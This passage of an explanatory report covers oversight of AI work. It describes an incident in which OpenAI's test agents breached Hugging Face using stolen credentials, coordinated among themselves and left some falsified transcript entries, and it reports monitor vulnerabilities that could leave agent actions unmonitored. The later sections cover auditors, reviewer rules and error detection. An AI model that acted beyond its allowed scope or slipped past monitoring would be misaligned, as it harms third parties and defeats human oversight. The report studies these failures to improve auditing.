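| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert at OpenAI | Staff linked it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
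| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had compromised an internal system | Staff took it offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | It contained the breach, informed law enforcement and published a disclosure |
| 19 July | Another alert reached OpenAI's security staff | They investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had used | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies compared evidence |

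On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found, and said that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. OpenAI then concluded that its agents were probably responsible. It announced this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

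Hugging Face and OpenAI each had evidence that the other needed. Hugging Face could see the damage but not its source, while OpenAI had seen suspicious activity on its own systems but didn't know about the damage elsewhere. An internal reviewer at OpenAI could have stopped the tests without outside help, but probably couldn't have discovered the full consequences as quickly from OpenAI's records.

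Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the communication between agents that another team had observed in May. The problem seems to have been more a failure to pass on what people had found than a failure to detect errors. The decision in June to let the test continue is harder to judge because OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

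### What the outside investigators added

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the same day as OpenAI's own account. The joint report includes a separate analysis of how many agents were involved and why they acted as they did, and an explanation of how complete the evidence was.

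The investigators began with about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning) that OpenAI had selected, and OpenAI later added about 200 more. To test how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had written. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but for only three of those could the investigators find the agent that wrote the message in their transcripts. OpenAI later found the agents for three more. It then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

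OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI chose the transcripts with a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. When the investigators repeated their test, they could link 99 of 100 messages to agents in the new set. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main communication channel.

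With the wider access, the investigators could now reconstruct the order of events, and they found that about 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the public account would have been much less complete. A company that hires an auditor could use the same test by letting the auditor draw a random sample from the full list of documents and check how many are in the files provided.

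METR took no payment for the investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the analysis, although agents running on it had taken part in the incident. They found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and once missed a large amount of data for a draft chart. The investigators checked its work where they could, but an outside reviewer who relies on an organisation's own tools may still miss some of the same things the organisation does.

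OpenAI also had considerable control over the investigation's scope and publication. The investigation covered seven agreed questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI had handled the incident. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The dates in the table therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's account, although Hugging Face's disclosure independently supports the part about its own detection.

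OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report. The investigators stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Even an unpaid reviewer has a reason to be tactful if they hope to be invited back.

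A second review was less transparent. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

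### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access to its systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies host such evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but if it offends Anthropic, it could lose that joint business as well as its fee.

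In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the terms. The researchers have work laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. It has given up the right to block METR's publications and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

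These terms would have avoided several of the problems in the OpenAI investigation. Researchers who can look around for themselves do not have to guess which data to request. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He is probably right about a complete audit, since six people can't read everything. But a small team can learn a lot from random samples, as the investigators at OpenAI did with 100 messages, if it can draw the samples itself.

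Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison omits an important difference: bank inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot decide to stop hosting them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
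- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalls asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" while watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access.

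The terms protect the evaluators' independence in some respects. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

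The agreements are a first phase, so OpenAI may widen access later. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment with broader access in early 2027. For now, Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives outsiders more freedom to find problems that nobody thought to put in the contract.

### Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to using independent external auditors. OpenAI presents its November agreements as a way of meeting that commitment. But Tom's Guide points out that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they can publish.

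Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require audits from 2028. A legal duty makes it harder for a company to cancel an audit whose findings it dislikes. Anthropic supported the bill, according to The Decoder, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for mandatory testing of AI models by qualified third parties. He also wants a government agency to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks.

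But a compulsory audit can be misleading if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution every year. Each plant normally hired its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal levels risked losing a client.

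The researchers randomly divided plants into two groups. Plants in one group continued to choose and pay their auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new system were far less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because the plants' operators expected the regulator to learn about violations.

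This is strong evidence that the terms of an audit can change what auditors report, because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. It does not show which part of the system mattered most, since the researchers changed at the same time how auditors were assigned, how they were paid and whether their work was rechecked. Rechecking audits of AI companies would also be harder, because nobody can check a judgement that an AI model is safe as simply as a technician can remeasure the pollution from a chimney.

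The first two changes would be easier to copy. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign an auditor to each company from a list of qualified organisations. Inside a large company, the finance director could similarly choose who audits each department's AI-drafted budgets and pay for the audits centrally, though they would still not be external audits.

### When is it better to keep the review inside?

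Internal reviewers can act much faster than outsiders. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff began removing the agents' access to its systems within hours. The outside investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI only on 29 July and published their findings four weeks later. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full independent investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. A supervisor who finds a serious error in a live system should therefore stop the damage before looking for an outsider.

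Confidentiality is another legitimate reason to keep a review in-house. AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, according to CNA. After the breach, Hugging Face analysed the attack with an AI model on its own computers, partly because the providers of commercial models had blocked its requests. This also kept stolen credentials and other sensitive data from leaving its systems. A finance manager may similarly hesitate to send an outsider a budget that reveals individual salaries.

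Insiders also understand the work better than outsiders do. The investigators at OpenAI interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth and needed their help to understand how the data had been assembled. They mistook one agent's name for a phase of a project and did not discover the error until their third visit. An employee who knew the system might have avoided this. Similarly, a manager who knows a business unit may see at once why its travel budget has risen.

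Insiders' speed, access and knowledge are often reason enough to have them check routine work. But insiders at OpenAI had the same advantages in June when they decided that the test could continue. An outsider is more useful for examining a decision like that, particularly if the people who made it would otherwise review it themselves.

A company can start with an internal review and bring in an outsider later, as long as it keeps the evidence. METR and Redwood could study the agents' reasoning weeks later because OpenAI still had the transcripts. A finance department would need to keep the AI's original drafts, the source documents and a record of who changed what, since an auditor could not tell from the approved budgets alone which errors the department had caught.

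## How do single decisions add up to an organisation's error detection?

Two organisations with equally good reviewers can let very different numbers of errors through. Much depends on whose approval releases the work and whether reviewers have time to read what people send them. Over time, it also matters whether anyone else hears about the errors reviewers correct.

### When two reviewers disagree

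A company with two reviewers needs a rule for drafts that one approves and the other rejects. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two such rules. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both decision-makers approve it. In a polyarchy, either can approve it alone. They were writing about whole economies, but the same arithmetic applies to budgets.

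Suppose two reviewers each approve 95% of sound drafts and 40% of faulty ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, about 90% of sound drafts get through (0.95²), along with 16% of faulty ones (0.4²). If either approval is enough, the company holds back a draft only when both reject it. About 99.8% of sound drafts get through (1 − 0.05²), but so do 64% of faulty ones (1 − 0.6²).

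This table applies the rules to 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty.

| Rule | Faulty drafts released | Sound drafts held back | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40 | 45 | 0 |
| Both must approve | 16 | 88 | 895 |
| Either approval is enough | 64 | 2 | 105 |
| Two of three must approve | 35 | 7 | about 1,130 |

The last row is an example of a committee. Sah and Stiglitz's later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), considers how many approvals a committee should require when each evaluation takes time. For both kinds of draft, requiring two approvals out of three is better than relying on one reviewer, but it more than doubles the reading, even if the third reviewer sees only the drafts on which the first two disagree.

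The choice between the two-reviewer rules depends on how much work each kind of mistake creates. Compared with one reviewer, accepting either approval releases 24 more faulty drafts and holds back 43 fewer sound ones. If each escaped error adds 590 minutes of work compared with one caught in time, as in Lijo's example, accepting either approval is worthwhile only when holding back a sound draft adds more than five and a half hours. This may be true of an urgent payment to a supplier, but it is unlikely for a routine budget.

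The difference between the rules shrinks if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. More than 16% of faulty drafts then get past both reviewers, and fewer than 64% get past at least one.

### Shopping for a willing approver

When a manager can take a rejected draft to a second reviewer, approval from either reviewer is enough, though the company may think it has one reviewer per draft. Each new reviewer has a 40% chance of approving a faulty draft, so 78% of faulty drafts would be approved by at least one of three reviewers, and 92% by at least one of five. Sound drafts gain little from extra reviewers because 95% pass the first time.

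Requiring two approvals does not solve the problem if the manager can keep asking more reviewers. With five possible reviewers, about 66% of faulty drafts would eventually get two approvals, compared with 16% if the company had named the two reviewers in advance.

Managers can let one approval outweigh one objection without meaning to cheat. For example, someone might doubt a travel budget, ask a friend, and drop the doubt when the friend says it looks fine. AI reviewers could make this habit easier, since a programmer can request another review within a minute. If the reviewer's verdict varies from one run to the next, a faulty change may get through on the third attempt.

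A company can prevent most of this by keeping every rejection on record with the draft. The next reviewer could still overrule a false alarm, but they would have to explain why, and the manager could not hide the first rejection.

### More escalation after weaker checks

In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the AI-employee label led managers at companies that list AI agents on their organisation charts to catch a smaller share of errors and request a second reviewer more often. This raises the question of whether extra escalation can make up for a careless first check. The experiment did not include the second reviews, so the second reviewers' work in the following illustration is invented.

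If the managers catch a share *c*₁ of the errors, escalate a share *s* of the work, and the second reviewers catch a share *c*₂ of the errors left in it, the total catch rate is

*c*₁ + (1 − *c*₁) × *s* × *c*₂.

| | AI-tool label | AI-employee label |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' own catch rate | 39% | 32% |
| Share of work escalated | 50% | 72% |
| Total catch rate if second reviewers find 40% of what remains | 51% | 52% |
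| Total catch rate if second reviewers find 20% of what remains | 45% | 42% |

The two groups catch almost the same number of errors in total if second reviewers are good, although colleagues have to do 44% more reviewing under the AI-employee label. If second reviewers are weaker, the extra escalation doesn't make up for the errors the managers missed. The totals are equal when second reviewers find about 38% of the remaining errors.

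That standard is demanding because a colleague as good as the managers in the tool group would catch 39% of errors in fresh work. They could find 38% of the errors left after a first check only if they had almost no tendency to miss the same errors as the first checker. If the dependence between the two checks were at the level rated high in the nuclear engineers' handbook, the colleague would find about 20% of the remaining errors.

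The escalation rate is also uncertain. If it is 68%, the lower rate implied by Wiles and colleagues' coefficients, second reviewers would have to find about 44% of the remaining errors to make up the difference.

### Does the right work reach the second reviewer?

The illustration assumes that managers are equally likely to escalate their work however many errors they missed in it. If they mostly escalate their worst reviews, the second reviewers have more to find. Suppose half of the managers in the tool group catch 20% of errors and the other half catch 58%, which still averages 39%. If second reviewers find 40% of the remaining errors, the total catch rate is 55% when only the weaker half escalate and 47% when only the stronger half do.

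Escalating the right half of the work would therefore catch almost as many errors as escalating 72% of it at random, which would bring these managers' total to 57%. But in the experiment, managers showed little sign of knowing which of their reviews were poor.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, suggests one reason. Participants were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some tasks than on others. They ran tests and inspected the agents' output, but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would expose a hidden defect. People who have just run several tests have reason to feel thorough, so a company that relies on them to escalate when unsure may get requests to check the wrong documents. The study is small, but its result fits the managers' experiment.

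A company could instead base escalation on something it can observe, such as which source documents the manager opened. That would at least identify drafts that nobody could have checked properly.

### When the review desk is full

Second reviewers can only find errors in work they have time to read. Suppose a company produces 1,000 drafts a week and its review desk can handle 600. If managers escalate half of the drafts, the desk receives 500 and has spare capacity for busier weeks. If they escalate 72%, it receives 720, and the backlog grows by 120 a week. After five weeks, a new draft waits about a week for review.

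The desk could keep up by releasing 120 drafts a week unread. In the illustration with good second reviewers, this would lower the total catch rate under the AI-employee label from 52% to 48%. Alternatively, the desk could read all 720 drafts but spend a sixth less time on each. By Koopman's search formula, the second reviewers' catch rate would then fall from 40% to 35%, and the total to 49%. Both totals are below the 51% for the managers who checked more carefully and escalated less.

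When the reviewers' desk is full, a manager who escalates another draft delays or displaces someone else's. The company could hire more reviewers or limit how many drafts each manager may escalate. A limit would make managers choose which drafts to escalate, but it would help only if they chose well.

### A software company that ran short of reviewers

A mid-sized software company faced this problem after its chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output. Each engineer had twelve months to double their number of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the company's code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

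The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, its volume of pull requests was 3.1 times that of early 2025, and about 90% of them were labelled as written by AI. The number of people reviewing code had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
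| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

On these figures, for every 100 changes in early 2025, people commented on about 39, and about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 changes for every 100 in early 2025. People commented on about 65 of those 310, so reviewers were not doing less work than before, but about 99 had no human review.

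The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong. Still, reviewers with twice the load probably did not read every change as closely as before, especially since the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

Waiting times fell in early 2026, mainly because more changes skipped human review. Among changes that got a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first edit to completion, up from about 63 hours before the surge. The company had also begun to let some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval.

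Other organisations may not have cut human review as much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, the same share as before AI agents were in use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Rates were much lower for the paper's "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents, but only about half of their changes got a human review even at the start of 2024.

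Review can be even lighter in open-source projects. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. These AI-assisted pull requests went through faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers with little responsibility for the code than when they came from core members. The opposite was true of pull requests written by people alone.

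### What merge and revert rates can show

Two simple measures of quality hardly changed at the software company. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that became part of the code, fell gradually from 91% to 85%. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

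A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because reviewers may have become more lenient and merged faulty changes along with sound ones. The revert rate is more informative, since a revert requires somebody to notice a problem in code that has already passed review. A sudden increase in obviously broken changes would probably have raised the revert rate, so He and colleagues reasonably treat the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

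But the revert rate doesn't measure how well the reviewers were doing. Suppose the share of faulty changes fell from 10% to 6.7% because the AI tools improved, while the reviewers' catch rate fell from 60% to 40%. In both periods, 4% of all changes would be faulty and escape review. The company would see a steady revert rate and might conclude that its reviews were as good as before.

Revert counts also leave out errors that nobody has noticed yet and errors that a developer fixes with a new change. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but total output rose faster. He and his colleagues had no records of outages or of how hard the new code would be to maintain.

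Some faults appear only when real customers use the software. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports on a survey of technology leaders. They rated AI-written code highly at review, yet most of their organisations had experienced at least one failure linked to it in live systems in the previous six months. The survey is by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems and so has an interest in finding that review is not enough.

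The software company was also unusually well suited to using AI. It had many new code repositories, set no spending limits on AI tools, and let its developers choose when to start using them. Its case shows how review can decline while the usual measures stay steady, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

### Errors that nobody hears about

Correcting an error in a draft protects the people who use that draft, but it doesn't prevent the same error in the next one unless the manager tells somebody. Suppose an AI tool takes an outdated hotel rate from a planning guideline and puts it into 40 travel budgets, one after another. A different manager checks each budget and has a 60% chance of noticing the error. If the managers correct what they find without reporting it, they will fix 24 budgets and miss 16 on average. If the first manager to notice reports the error and someone updates the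 guideline straight away, fewer than one faulty budget will get out on average.

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, studied this problem in nursing. They analysed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, eight of which they had chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 failures, such as missing supplies, broken equipment or incorrect information.

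In first-order problem solving, a nurse who runs out of clean linen finds some elsewhere and carries on. In second-order problem solving, the nurse also does something about the cause. According to *Role of lean leadership in the lean maturity—second-order problem-solving relationship*, this can mean telling the manager or the department responsible, suggesting a cause and a remedy, making a change, or checking that a change has worked.

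PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, which summarises related research, reports that 93% of nurses took the quick fix. It mentions only one instance in which the hospital changed its system to stop the problem recurring. Nurses had little spare time, and those who reported small failures risked a reputation as complainers.

The most experienced nurses were especially good at working around problems and went back to their patients feeling satisfied, but their skill did not help the organisation learn. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that "there's no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures". A finance manager who can correct a travel budget in two minutes may likewise see no reason to spend ten more reporting the error, though the report could save other managers hours.

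The comparison is limited because 86% of the failures were obstacles such as missing supplies, not errors in somebody's work. A nurse runs into an obstacle without looking for it, while a manager has to find a wrong figure. But once the manager has found it, they are tempted to fix it and move on, much as a nurse is.

People also need to feel safe enough to report errors. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She defines psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work. This is a correlation, so learning well may have made teams feel safer.

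A company that judges departments by how few errors they report will discourage the reports it needs. If one department reports 60 errors in 1,000 drafts and another reports 30, the company can't tell why from the reports alone. The second department may have a better AI tool. It may also have as many errors as the first but find only half as many, or find just as many but report only half of them.

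### Using random audits to find the true error rate

A random audit of drafts that reviewers have passed can help estimate how many errors they missed. In the earlier example, an AI tool drafted 1,000 budgets, and the supervisor caught 60 of the 100 faulty ones. If the supervisor reports all 60, the company knows that the error rate is at least 6%. If an auditor then checks a random 100 of the other 940 drafts and finds errors in four, that suggests the supervisor missed about 38 faulty budgets. The estimated error rate would then be about 10%, and the estimated catch rate about 61%.

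One small audit gives only a rough estimate of the supervisor's catch rate. If it finds four errors in 100 passed drafts, the true share with errors could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, so the catch rate could be as low as 39% or as high as 85%. If the company produced a similar batch each week and audited 100 passed drafts from each, a quarter's results would narrow the range to roughly 54% to 67%, as long as the tool and the supervisor stayed much the same. The auditor also has to be far more thorough than the supervisor, which is equally true when a company counts clean audits to decide when to stop checking.

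The sample must be random because people and software choose drafts for reasons that can skew the error rate. If managers escalate the budgets that look most doubtful, second reviewers will find errors in a larger share of them than they would in the whole batch, and the company will think its tool is worse than it is. If managers escalate only the kinds of error they recognise, the other kinds will never show up in the figures.

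### Checking what the AI did not flag

Chohlas-Wood's simulation of payment reviews in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, shows what a state can lose if it checks only the cases that an AI flags. It covered the 48 contiguous states and Washington, DC. In 27 of these 49 jurisdictions, the estimated payment error rate was at or above 6%, the level at which states must start to pay part of the benefits. The simulation compared three ways to bring it down:

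- Checking only the potential errors flagged by AI brought 19 of the 27 below 6%.
- Checking cases in order of a statistical risk score, without AI flags, brought 25 below it.
- Checking the AI's flags first, then the unflagged cases in order of risk, brought 26 below it.

In California, for example, reviewing AI flags alone was enough to reach the target, and took about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores needed. In Massachusetts, by contrast, reviewers ran out of flags while the error rate was still above 6%, because too many of the errors left no trace in the documents. More staff would have helped only if they looked at something the AI had not flagged.

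Checking unflagged cases also protects a state that has misjudged what its AI can detect. When Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI could recognise fewer kinds of error, flags alone succeeded in only 14 of the 27 jurisdictions, while the combined method succeeded in 25. When the AI could also detect information that applicants had left out, both methods succeeded in all 27.

Even the combined method fell short in Washington, DC, where the reviews eliminated 55% of payment errors by value and the city needed to eliminate about 57%. One reason is that reviewers who checked a flag did not search the rest of that case. Similarly, a manager who checks only the figure an AI has highlighted could miss a second error in the same budget.

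The simulation probably makes the target look easier to meet than it is, because it uses public data with error rates generally lower than the official ones and picks the best set of checks for each state with hindsight. It also does not measure whether extra reviews would delay food assistance for families who are entitled to it.

In the combined method, reviewers work through the unflagged cases from the highest risk down rather than sampling them at random. The states' separate monthly audits do use random samples, and they provided the error records for the whole simulation, including the data that trained the risk scores. A finance department that had examined only flagged budgets could not run a similar comparison, because it would have no record of the errors in the rest.
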